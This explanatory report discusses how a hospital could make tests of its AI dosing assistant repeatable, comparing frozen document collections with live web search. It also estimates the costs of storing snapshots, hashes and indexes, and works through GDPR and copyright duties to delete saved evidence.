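Saved pages show what the assistant read, but not why the search engine chose them. The hospital can document its own index, but not a commercial search engine's. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as black boxes whose contents constantly change. When one AI system beats another with live search, researchers may not know whether the model or the search engine made the difference. Cryptographic proofs of correct search would help only if the search company published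 a commitment to its index and renewed it after every update.

Users may see even less of what a ready-made research agent read. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares several of these agents. The open system Tongyi Deep Research records its queries, the pages it retrieved and its intermediate summaries, while Google's Gemini Deep Research gives only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found there. A hospital using a service like Gemini Deep Research can't save the pages as the model read them and can only visit the addresses later, when the pages may have changed.

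Filtering search results to pages from before 1 March doesn't recreate a search run on 1 March, because the engine still uses today's index and ranking. The engine's date for a page may be wrong, pages deleted since then are missing, and the links lead to the current text.

Web archives can do better for a single page. Most public ones support Memento, a protocol that lets software request the archived version of a page closest to a given date. But the software must already have the page's address, and the closest version may be months away from that date. Neither service can show which five pages the assistant would have found on 1 March.

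### Frozen substitutes for the web

Researchers who need repeatable results have built fixed collections to use in place of the web. Chen and colleagues started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. BrowseComp contains only questions and answers, so the team first had to find pages that supported each answer.

The team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to search for evidence. Software downloaded the pages that o3 cited. Fourteen students checked whether the pages supported every part of the answer and marked the relevant passages. If support was missing, they searched for it for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The students' work took over 400 hours. The team also added misleading pages, which it found by splitting each question into simpler ones and searching Google with those. The corpus has 100,195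 documents. On average, each question has about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

Only 830 of the questions remained at the end.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| o3 gave no usable evidence, because of a formatting error or low confidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| Software could not download at least one cited page, in some cases because o3 had invented the address | 137 | 1,005 |
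| The question failed the human check | 175 | 830 |

Questions most often failed the human check because the students could not find enough evidence. Another 42 questions needed distances from Google Maps, which the team thought saved pages could not properly replace. Thirteen had ambiguous or multiple answers. Others had wrong answers in the original set, including one that confused two people with the same name.

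In *UniACE*, a system for testing AI agents under common conditions, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) say instead that the excluded questions had become unanswerable because web addresses had expired or pages had changed. That can explain at most a small part of the loss, because the original set contained no supporting addresses that could expire, and Chen and colleagues don't list expired pages among their reasons. The drop from 1,266 to 830 therefore doesn't measure how quickly web pages expire or change.

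Zhu and colleagues then tried to restore the other 436 questions. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 searched the web for new evidence, and software saved the pages and removed menus and advertisements. GPT-4o then shortened the text and was told to keep every fact. The team left the original questions and answers unchanged. New pages can't correct a wrong answer or clarify an ambiguous question, so results on the restored questions deserve less trust than results on the 830.

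A corpus of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. To test whether size affected the results, Chen and colleagues added millions of ordinary web pages, for a total of 9.8 million documents. This is about 98 times the original size, although the paper says ten times. They then retested two fairly weak models. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embedding search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. Embedding search was still better, but its lead shrank from 6.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Tests on a small frozen corpus may therefore show which search method is better but exaggerate its advantage.

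Newer collections are much larger. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) describes one with 197 million web pages (about 3.8 TB) in which the same query always returns the same pages in the same order.

Tests on the largest collections can also have very few questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses one test with 232 questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles and another with 57 questions over 553 million documents. With 57 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±13 points.

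### Frozen and live results compared

Zhu and colleagues ran the same models with the same surrounding software on the live web and on saved pages. They tested the models on factual questions from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, and on tasks from MultiAgentBench in which a team of agents reads papers and proposes a research idea.

| Test | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
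| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were 7 to 38 points higher with saved pages. Zhu and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't measure the instability of the web. They built the saved collections around the benchmarks' own reference pages, which made the collections more likely to contain the evidence. The saved text was also much cleaner. On the BFCL questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B read about 127,000 tokens per question on the live web and 17,000 with saved pages.

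Individual runs show what can go wrong on the live web. One question asked for the current headmaster of a school. The school's website repeatedly blocked the agent, and other sites named the incoming headmaster, so the agent ran out of steps. With saved pages, it found the answer on the school's own site. Another question asked for the mayor of a fighter's hometown. The search engine emphasised the fighter's birthplace, but the answer key used a different city, so the agent could not score even though its reading was arguably reasonable.

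A third question was who, according to Forbes, was China's richest person in April 2025. The agent gave the wrong name on the live web because of an outdated search result, but gave the name in the answer key when it used saved pages. Saving the pages made the result repeatable, but the saved text that Zhu and colleagues quote doesn't establish the answer, because it puts that person second in an unnamed ranking.

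Frozen and live results don't always differ this much. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a free search service over two large public collections of web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. Research agents using it performed about as well as those using commercial search. The agents wrote reports on broad questions, for which many different pages may be good enough. The hospital's dosing questions are more like the BFCL ones, where one missing page can change the result.

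A frozen test leaves out much of what can go wrong in real use, such as blocked websites, outdated search results and newly published pages. Vuong and colleagues accept that their frozen setting "abstracts away the dynamics of the live web", but they use it because it lets other researchers repeat the experiments and compare systems fairly.

Supporters of frozen corpora can reply that a live test produces a score but no explanation for it. Freezing the corpus let Chen and colleagues change one part of the system at a time. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions with keyword search, 35.4% with embedding search and 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents. Its main weakness was therefore finding the evidence rather than reading it. On the live web, nobody could have supplied the complete evidence or repeated the searches.

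This separation has limits. *DRBench Pro* (2026) gives a group of language models the same snapshot, search tools and budget, and turns off their built-in web search. It also evaluates finished products such as o3 Deep Research, which use their own search. The models can be compared on equal terms, but customers who buy a finished product also get its search.

The software around the model also affects the result. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in two programs with the same search tools and access to the live web. It answered "I do not know" after three steps in one program and found the right answer after five in the other.

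For the hospital, failing a test on a frozen snapshot is more informative than passing one. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose when given clean and complete pages, it is unlikely to be safer on the live web. If it passes, the hospital has evidence for a claim about that snapshot, but the live service may still do much worse, so a claim about live search needs live tests as well.

### Saving what the assistant reads

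The hospital can copy only the small part of the web that the assistant uses. For every search, the software would save the query, the ordered list of results, the time and each page the assistant opened. It should also save refusals and error messages, because a blocked page can change the answer as much as a false one. ContextNest's planned staging area for live results would work in a similar way. At 2,000 questions a day and five pages per question, the hospital would save 10,000 pages a day, or as many as its storage and its contract with the search company allow.

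These captures let an auditor see the evidence behind a particular answer. They also allow a limited repeat of the March test. If the assistant always searches with the user's exact question, the software can return the saved pages to a new model in June to test how it responds.

An agent that writes its own queries is harder to test with saved search results. In June it may search for "gentamicin interval renal impairment" instead of "gentamicin dose kidney failure", the query it used in March, and no saved result exists for the new wording. The software then has to stop, search the live web or use the results of a similar query, and either of the last two means the test is no longer an exact repeat. Running each question several times in March would collect more of the likely queries, but never all of them.

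The captures also leave out pages that the search engine failed to return. If a regulator's warning was online on 1 March but the engine ranked it fiftieth, the record does not include it. To find such omissions, the hospital would need a list of important pages from another source, such as the regulator's own list of recent warnings.

### Approved sites and delayed pages

The hospital could instead limit the assistant to perhaps 40 approved websites, run by regulators, guideline bodies and drug manufacturers. If the hospital has permission to copy these sites, it can download their pages every night and build its own index. The pages then become part of an ordinary corpus, with hashes, snapshots and known search settings. Using a commercial search engine with a filter for the same 40 sites is less work, but the hospital still can't inspect the engine's index or ranking.

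A site's contents and ownership can change after the hospital approves it. When an organisation stops paying for its web address, somebody else can register it. In the ten image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were at expired addresses, and the older collections generally had more. Major regulators are unlikely to lose their addresses, but a small specialist society might. The hospital would have to check regularly who owns each site, and remove an address as soon as its registration lapses.

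Approved sites may also block automated visitors, as the school's website did. If the assistant then turns to a weaker source, the filter has made matters worse. It is safer for the assistant to tell the nurse that it could not open the official page.

Another precaution is to wait before using new or changed pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could hold each copy of an article for a day, then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Of the reversed edits in their data, about half were reversed within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave about a fifth as many bad edits in the copy. The data exclude errors that nobody noticed, so the real benefit is smaller than these figures suggest.

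The delay works only if someone is likely to correct the page before it ends. Wikipedia has thousands of volunteers looking for bad edits, but an error on a manufacturer's website may stay up for months. Waiting would also delay urgent safety warnings, which were why the hospital added web search. The hospital could accept the regulator's pages at once, hold pages from openly edited sites for a day, and ask a pharmacist to read any changed page about the dose of a high-risk drug.

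### Retesting on dated snapshots

With nightly copies of the approved sites, the hospital could keep one snapshot a month and run its safety test on each. It could then measure how much the changed pages affected the answers by asking every question twice on each snapshot, as Ning and Li do.

The answer key needs a date too. BFCL's question about China's richest person specifies April 2025 because the right answer can change. The answers to many dosing questions can also change. If the regulator lowers a maximum dose between March and June, a test with the March key would penalise the assistant for reading the June page correctly.

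Updating the answer key could take more work than saving the pages. Chen and colleagues' students spent about 24 minutes on each question they checked. At that rate, reviewing all 1,000 of the hospital's test questions would take 400 hours, which pharmacists could hardly manage every month. They could instead recheck only the questions for which the search now returns different passages, plus a small random sample of the rest to catch errors in the old key.

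Snapshots also age between tests. The 197 million pages in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* came from a June 2025 crawl, so they were about 17 months old when the paper appeared. A monthly snapshot is far more current but still can't contain a warning published yesterday. To test the assistant on newer pages, the hospital could ask it about 20 test questions a day on the live web and save every page it opens. If the assistant fails a question there that it passed on the snapshot, staff can rerun the question several times on the saved live pages to see whether the pages or ordinary variation caused the failure.

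## What the records cost and when they must be deleted

The hospital is now keeping old document versions, frozen indexes, signed records and saved web pages. Storing them costs very little, but the staff time and slower updates are a much larger burden. The hospital also can't keep everything, because patients, publishers and search companies can sometimes insist that it delete some of them.

### Storage for three corpora

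Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists ordinary storage at $0.000027397 per gibibyte (GiB) per hour, which is $0.24 per year or $0.02 per month. A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte. Archive storage, for files that people rarely read, costs $0.0144 per GiB per year. Prices vary by region.

The hospital's documents take up 5 GB. The parts of the English Wikipedia copy dated 1 September 2025 total 25.5 GB of compressed text. The August 2026 release from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web, is far bigger, with 2.14 billion pages. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, give the compressed size of the full captures as 84.78 TiB. A TiB is 1,024 GiB, so at $0.24 per GiB, a year of ordinary storage costs 84.78 × 1,024 × $0.24, or about $20,800.

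An embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes 4,096 bytes, so the hospital's million embeddings take 4.1 GB. Wikipedia counted over 5 billion words in its English articles in March 2026, enough for about 20 million chunks of 250 words. For Common Crawl, the table uses an assumed five chunks per page.

| | Hospital | English Wikipedia | Common Crawl, one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 GB | 25.5 GB | 93 TB |
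| Embeddings | 4.1 GB | 82 GB | 44 TB |
| Documents, a year of ordinary storage | $1.12 | $5.70 | $20,800 |
| Documents, a year of archive storage | $0.07 | $0.34 | $1,250 |
| Embeddings, a year of ordinary storage | $0.92 | $18 | $9,800 |

Common Crawl also publishes the extracted text alone. At 5.84 TiB, it costs about $1,400 a year to store, but it lacks the original bytes. Even the full captures are incomplete, because the crawler cuts off content beyond 5 MiB.

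Archive storage is cheap, but reading the data back is expensive. Google charges $0.05 per GiB for retrieval, so reading the Common Crawl release once to check its hashes would cost about $4,300, more than storing it for three years. Google also bills every archived file for at least 365 days, even if the customer deletes it sooner.

For small files, the upload fees can exceed the storage cost. Sending the hospital's 50,000 documents to the archive one by one costs $2.50, while storing them for a year costs $0.07. Packing them into one large file avoids the fee for each document but makes it harder to delete a single document later.

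AWS's *Amazon S3* can check files already in its storage more cheaply, at $0.004 per GB plus $1 per million files and $0.25 per job. One check would cost the hospital about $0.32 and a holder of the Common Crawl release about $350. The customer relies on AWS to compute the checksums correctly.

The Wikipedia copy shows why an organisation should check what it downloads. The bug report *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) describes a combined file that was far too large, at 80.4 GB. Another user found that the official checksum files were the wrong size as well. An engineer found nothing wrong with the separate parts and suspected that the program joining them had restarted several times, adding to a leftover file on each attempt.

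A later download may not match an earlier one anyway, because Wikimedia, which publishes the copies, has deprecated this format in favour of a newer export. The same articles will have a different hash in the new format.

### Time to compute hashes

Hashing is quick unless the corpus is enormous. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks AI models and datasets as they load onto a GPU. With the slowest hash function, an ordinary processor took 26 seconds to hash an 8,623 MB model, or about 0.33 GB per second. At that speed, the hospital's documents would take 15 seconds and the Wikipedia copy 77 seconds.

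Hashing the Common Crawl captures would take 78 hours on one processor core. The captures are split into 100,000 files, so 100 cores working in parallel could finish in under an hour if the disks could supply 33 GB per second. These estimates are cautious, since Chantasantitam and colleagues loaded and hashed 5.5 GB in about three seconds.

With its fastest memory layout, Sentry hashed models on a GPU 11 to 269 times faster than on a CPU. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. A hospital has little reason to buy a GPU to save 15 seconds. In Sentry's dataset tests, loading the data took up to 84% of the total time.

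For datasets, Sentry adds hashes together instead of joining them in a Merkle tree:

L = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + ... + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here h(M) is the hash of one item. Software treats each hash as a row of 16-bit numbers and adds the rows column by column, discarding any carry beyond 16 bits, so q is 2¹⁶. The order of the items doesn't matter. If a pharmacist edits a protocol, the software subtracts the old hash and adds the new one without reprocessing the other 49,999 documents. The hospital would still do better with a Merkle tree, which, unlike a sum, allows a short proof that a document was in the collection. Updating a tree of 50,000 documents takes only about 17 hash calculations per edit.

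Storing a hash for every item also takes some space. In Sentry's tests, 64-byte hashes and source labels added 6.5% to the size of a collection of tiny images and 5% to a collection of short texts. The hospital's documents average 100 KB, so a 32-byte hash for each adds 0.03%. Signing a record with a single model hash took Sentry about nine milliseconds.

### A year of history at the hospital

One snapshot is cheap, but the hospital could keep one for every day. The table shows the monthly bill at Google's ordinary rate, at the end of a year, for several ways of keeping that year's history.

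| What the hospital keeps | Calculation | Size | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents, every day | 365 × 5 GB | 1.8 TB | $34 |
| First copy plus changed documents | 5 GB + 365 × 50 MB | 23 GB | $0.43 |
| The whole index, every day | 365 × 4.1 GB | 1.5 TB | $28 |
| First embeddings plus changed ones | 4.1 GB + 365 × 41 MB | 19 GB | $0.35 |
| Twelve tested indexes | 12 × 4.1 GB | 49 GB | $0.92 |

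A year of daily indexes takes about 64 times as much space as a year of documents stored as changes. Version control saves little space on an HNSW index, which is usually one large file that changes with every update.

Embeddings are also large compared with the text they represent. A chunk of 250 English words takes about 1.5 KB, and its embedding takes 4 KB regardless of the chunk's length. Even one embedding per Common Crawl page would take 8.8 TB, more than the compressed text of the pages.

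Keeping only the twelve tested indexes saves 97% of the space. But if the live corpus changes daily, the hospital has no exact index for the other 353 days, and a rebuilt one may return different passages. The hospital can avoid most of these gaps by putting only tested releases into service, so that the archived index is the one the nurses used. It would still need to save a separate copy of the index for each urgent correction.

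With exact search, the hospital can save only the embeddings that changed, which takes 19 GB a year. Either way, it should archive old indexes as ordinary files, because AWS charges $0.06 per GB per month to keep embeddings ready for searching, three times Google's rate for ordinary storage. Uploading them costs another $0.20 per GB.

### Costs other than storage

Suppose a pharmacist's time costs $60 an hour. If each answer takes two minutes to grade, grading a 1,000-question test takes 33 hours and costs $2,000. Twelve tests a year cost $24,000, more than a thousand times the cost of storing the tested snapshots. If the retrieved passages had changed for a fifth of the answers, and the hospital regraded only those answers, one test would cost $400.

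Reviewing documents can cost even more. Having pharmacists read 400 unsigned changes a day, at five minutes each, would cost $730,000 a year. Reading only the 20 that concern high-risk drugs would cost $36,500. Not all of that is a record-keeping cost, since a careful hospital would review dosing documents even if no AI system searched them.

Rebuilding an index takes little time at the hospital's scale. At 500 chunks a second, embedding a million chunks would take 33 minutes and embedding Wikipedia's 20 million would take 11 hours. Common Crawl's 10.7 billion would take 248 days on one machine, so an organisation with a corpus that large has a much stronger reason to keep its finished index.

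If records are signed, somebody has to protect the private key, replace it on schedule and revoke it after a theft. That person also has to keep old certificates and renew timestamps before the algorithms behind them become weak, or an auditor may be unable to rely on a ten-year-old signature. The amount of work hardly depends on the number of documents, so it is a greater burden for a small clinic than for a large hospital.

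Slower updates can leave dangerous errors in service for longer. Suppose releases come every 28 days, ten of the 14,000 changes each correct a dangerous error, and staff recognise eight of those ten as urgent. The other two errors stay in service for weeks.

### Duties to delete

A snapshot is good evidence because nobody changes it, but the law can require changes. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for using it. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. UK law gives a similar right.

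The right to erasure has exceptions. An organisation can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, serve certain public health purposes or defend a legal claim. It can also keep data for research or public archives if erasure would seriously impair that work. A hospital can therefore usually keep a patient's medical record, though it would find it harder to justify keeping the patient's name in twelve old search indexes. Even when nobody asks for erasure, the GDPR bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so keeping every snapshot forever is a poor default.

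The same conflict arises with blockchains, which use linked hashes to make old entries hard to change. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. The Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance. By the same reasoning, the hospital could not refuse a valid deletion request on the grounds that it would change a Merkle root.

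Copyright is a separate issue because every snapshot is a copy. A publisher's licence may let the hospital search drug monographs during a subscription but require it to delete all copies afterwards. EU copyright law lets research organisations keep copies made for text and data mining, including to verify research results. Other organisations can keep such copies only for as long as the mining requires, and only if the publisher has not opted out. It is uncertain whether either rule covers a snapshot kept for a safety audit, so the hospital should negotiate the right to keep one sealed copy for audits after the licence ends.

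Wikipedia's open licence allows permanent copies of its text with attribution, but the biographies contain personal data. For the wider web, Common Crawl publishes a registry of legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers. It rejects an accusation in *The Atlantic* that it lied to publishers about its activities. An organisation with its own copy of a Common Crawl release has to decide separately whether a later opt-out affects that copy.

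Search companies' contracts often limit the storage of results. If the hospital may keep search results for 30 days, it must delete those from the 1 March test by 31 March, before the auditor arrives in June. The hospital could ask the auditor to examine the results in March and sign a report, or choose a provider that sells storage rights. It might also keep pages downloaded directly from the websites, if their terms allow it.

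### One erasure request

Suppose the March corpus includes a report on a gentamicin overdose that names a patient. In July the patient asks the hospital to erase the data. The hospital has to keep the original report in the medical record, but decides it has no grounds for keeping a copy that names the patient in the assistant's corpus.

| Where the data is | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|
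| PDF and extracted text | Delete the stored files that the snapshots share |
| Twenty chunks and their embeddings | Remove them from the live index and all archived indexes |
| March test log | Remove the passages, prompts and answers that identify the patient |
| Manifests | Replace the file name if it contains the patient's name |
| Backups and the auditor's copies | Delete them or let them expire on a short schedule, and notify the auditor |

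The hospital has to delete the embeddings because researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings alone. If it uses an HNSW index in Faiss, it has to rebuild the index, because hiding the entries from searches doesn't delete them. Cloud services may also keep deleted data for a while. AWS removes deleted embeddings from search results at once but can take up to a day to free the space. Google Cloud bills customers for old versions and "soft-deleted" files, which users can still restore, so the hospital has to delete those too.

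Deletion is simplest if all the snapshots share one stored copy of the report. With a year of full daily copies, staff might have to delete the report more than a hundred times. If they packed each snapshot into a single archive file, they would have to rewrite every archive that contained it.

The hospital could leave the report's hash in the Merkle tree so that the other documents can still be checked against the March root. But anyone with a copy of the report could then confirm that the March corpus included it.

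Whether that hash is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they can find out. Under the GDPR, data is personal if somebody could identify the person using means they are reasonably likely to use. The hash probably remains personal data for the hospital, which still has the original report in the medical record and can easily match the hash to the patient.

An outsider can't feasibly guess the full text of a long report from its hash, but a short chunk can be easy to guess. Suppose a chunk contains one standard sentence with a patient's name, a dose and a date. With 100,000 patients, 100 possible doses and 365 dates, there are 3.65 billion possible versions. A graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second could try them all in less than half a second. Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in 2019 that a hash is easier to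 reverse when there are fewer possible inputs.

An auditor who has only the root of the hash tree is in a better position, because testing a guess would also require the neighbouring hashes. In a 2025 case, EDPS v SRB, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person.

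The hospital can prevent guessing by adding a long random value, called a salt, to each document or chunk before hashing it:

leaf = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ document)

If the hospital later deletes the document and every copy of its salt, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash, even with the original report. This includes any copy an auditor received as part of a membership proof. Salts of 32 bytes for all 50,000 documents take up 1.6 MB. The hospital has to add them before the March test, because adding them later would change the root.

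The hospital can still rerun most of the March test. Suppose the log shows that three of the 1,000 questions retrieved passages from the deleted report. With exact search, removing a passage can't change the results of a search that didn't return it, so the other 997 questions still produce the same prompts. For the remaining three, lower-ranked passages move up and the answers may change. The hospital can keep the original grades for those three, but nobody can check them against the full evidence any more. With HNSW, rebuilding the index may also have changed the other 997 results, so staff have to compare them with the saved lists of passages.

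### Keeping evidence after a deletion

Some organisations encrypt each document with its own key and destroy the key when they have to erase the document. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including copies on backup tapes, where single files cannot be deleted. The hospital would need 50,000 keys, about 1.6 MB in total, stored outside the permanent backups. A single key for the whole snapshot would not work, because destroying it would erase all the documents.

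Destroying the encryption key is most useful for erasing backups. The search software needs readable embeddings, so an unencrypted index stays readable after the documents' key is destroyed. If a copy of the key survives, the documents can also still be decrypted. The European Data Protection Board treats encrypted personal data as still personal, and a regulator may not accept key destruction where the hospital could have deleted the file.

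A redacted snapshot preserves more of the test. Staff replace the report with a version that keeps the medical lesson without the patient's name. They then compute a new root and sign a statement that gives both roots, the position of the changed document, the date and the legal reason. The auditor can compare the two lists of hashes to confirm that nothing else changed. The new text has a new embedding, so the hospital should rerun the test searches. The patient may still be identifiable if the report describes a 71-year-old on the renal ward on 3 February.

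An organisation could use a false erasure request to remove an embarrassing document, such as a protocol that caused an overdose. Someone outside the team responsible for the assistant should therefore check each request and sign the deletion record.

A third party could hold the snapshot so that the hospital can't quietly alter it. But a custodian acting for the hospital still has to delete personal data when the hospital tells it to, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. A copyright licence may also forbid the transfer. For routine releases, the custodian needs to hold only the roots and signed test results, which contain no documents. Full copies make sense when the hospital has a strong motive to change the evidence, as it might after a death.

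### Who should keep what, and for how long

Once its high-risk duties apply, the EU AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation, including test reports, for ten years after a system goes on the market. Providers and organisations using the systems will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. The Act doesn't set a separate period for the documents a system searches or their indexes. The periods below are suggestions for a dosing assistant, and national rules on medical records or legal claims may require longer ones.

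| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Roots, release statements, test scores, signatures | Hospital and auditor | Ten years after the release leaves service |
| Documents, index and prompts for a tested release | Hospital | Two years after it leaves service, minus anything it has to erase |
| Questions, retrieved passages and answers from live use | Hospital | At least six months, longer only for a stated purpose |
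| Search company's results | Hospital | As long as the contract allows |
| Full snapshot behind a serious incident | Hospital and an independent custodian | Until the investigation and any court case end |

Ten years of changed documents and monthly indexes would take about 680 GB, which costs around $9 a year in archive storage, so cost is no reason to choose short retention periods. The reasons to delete are privacy, licences and the work of finding one person's data in many old copies. The two-year period assumes that hospitals discover most dosing errors within that time. A hospital that often discovers them later should keep the files longer.

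If the hospital has another assistant that answers questions about parking and canteen hours, it can keep far fewer records for that one, because the risk of a wrong closing time doesn't justify keeping two years of staff members' questions. The hospital would only need to keep the root and test result for the current release, and the files until the next release passes its test.
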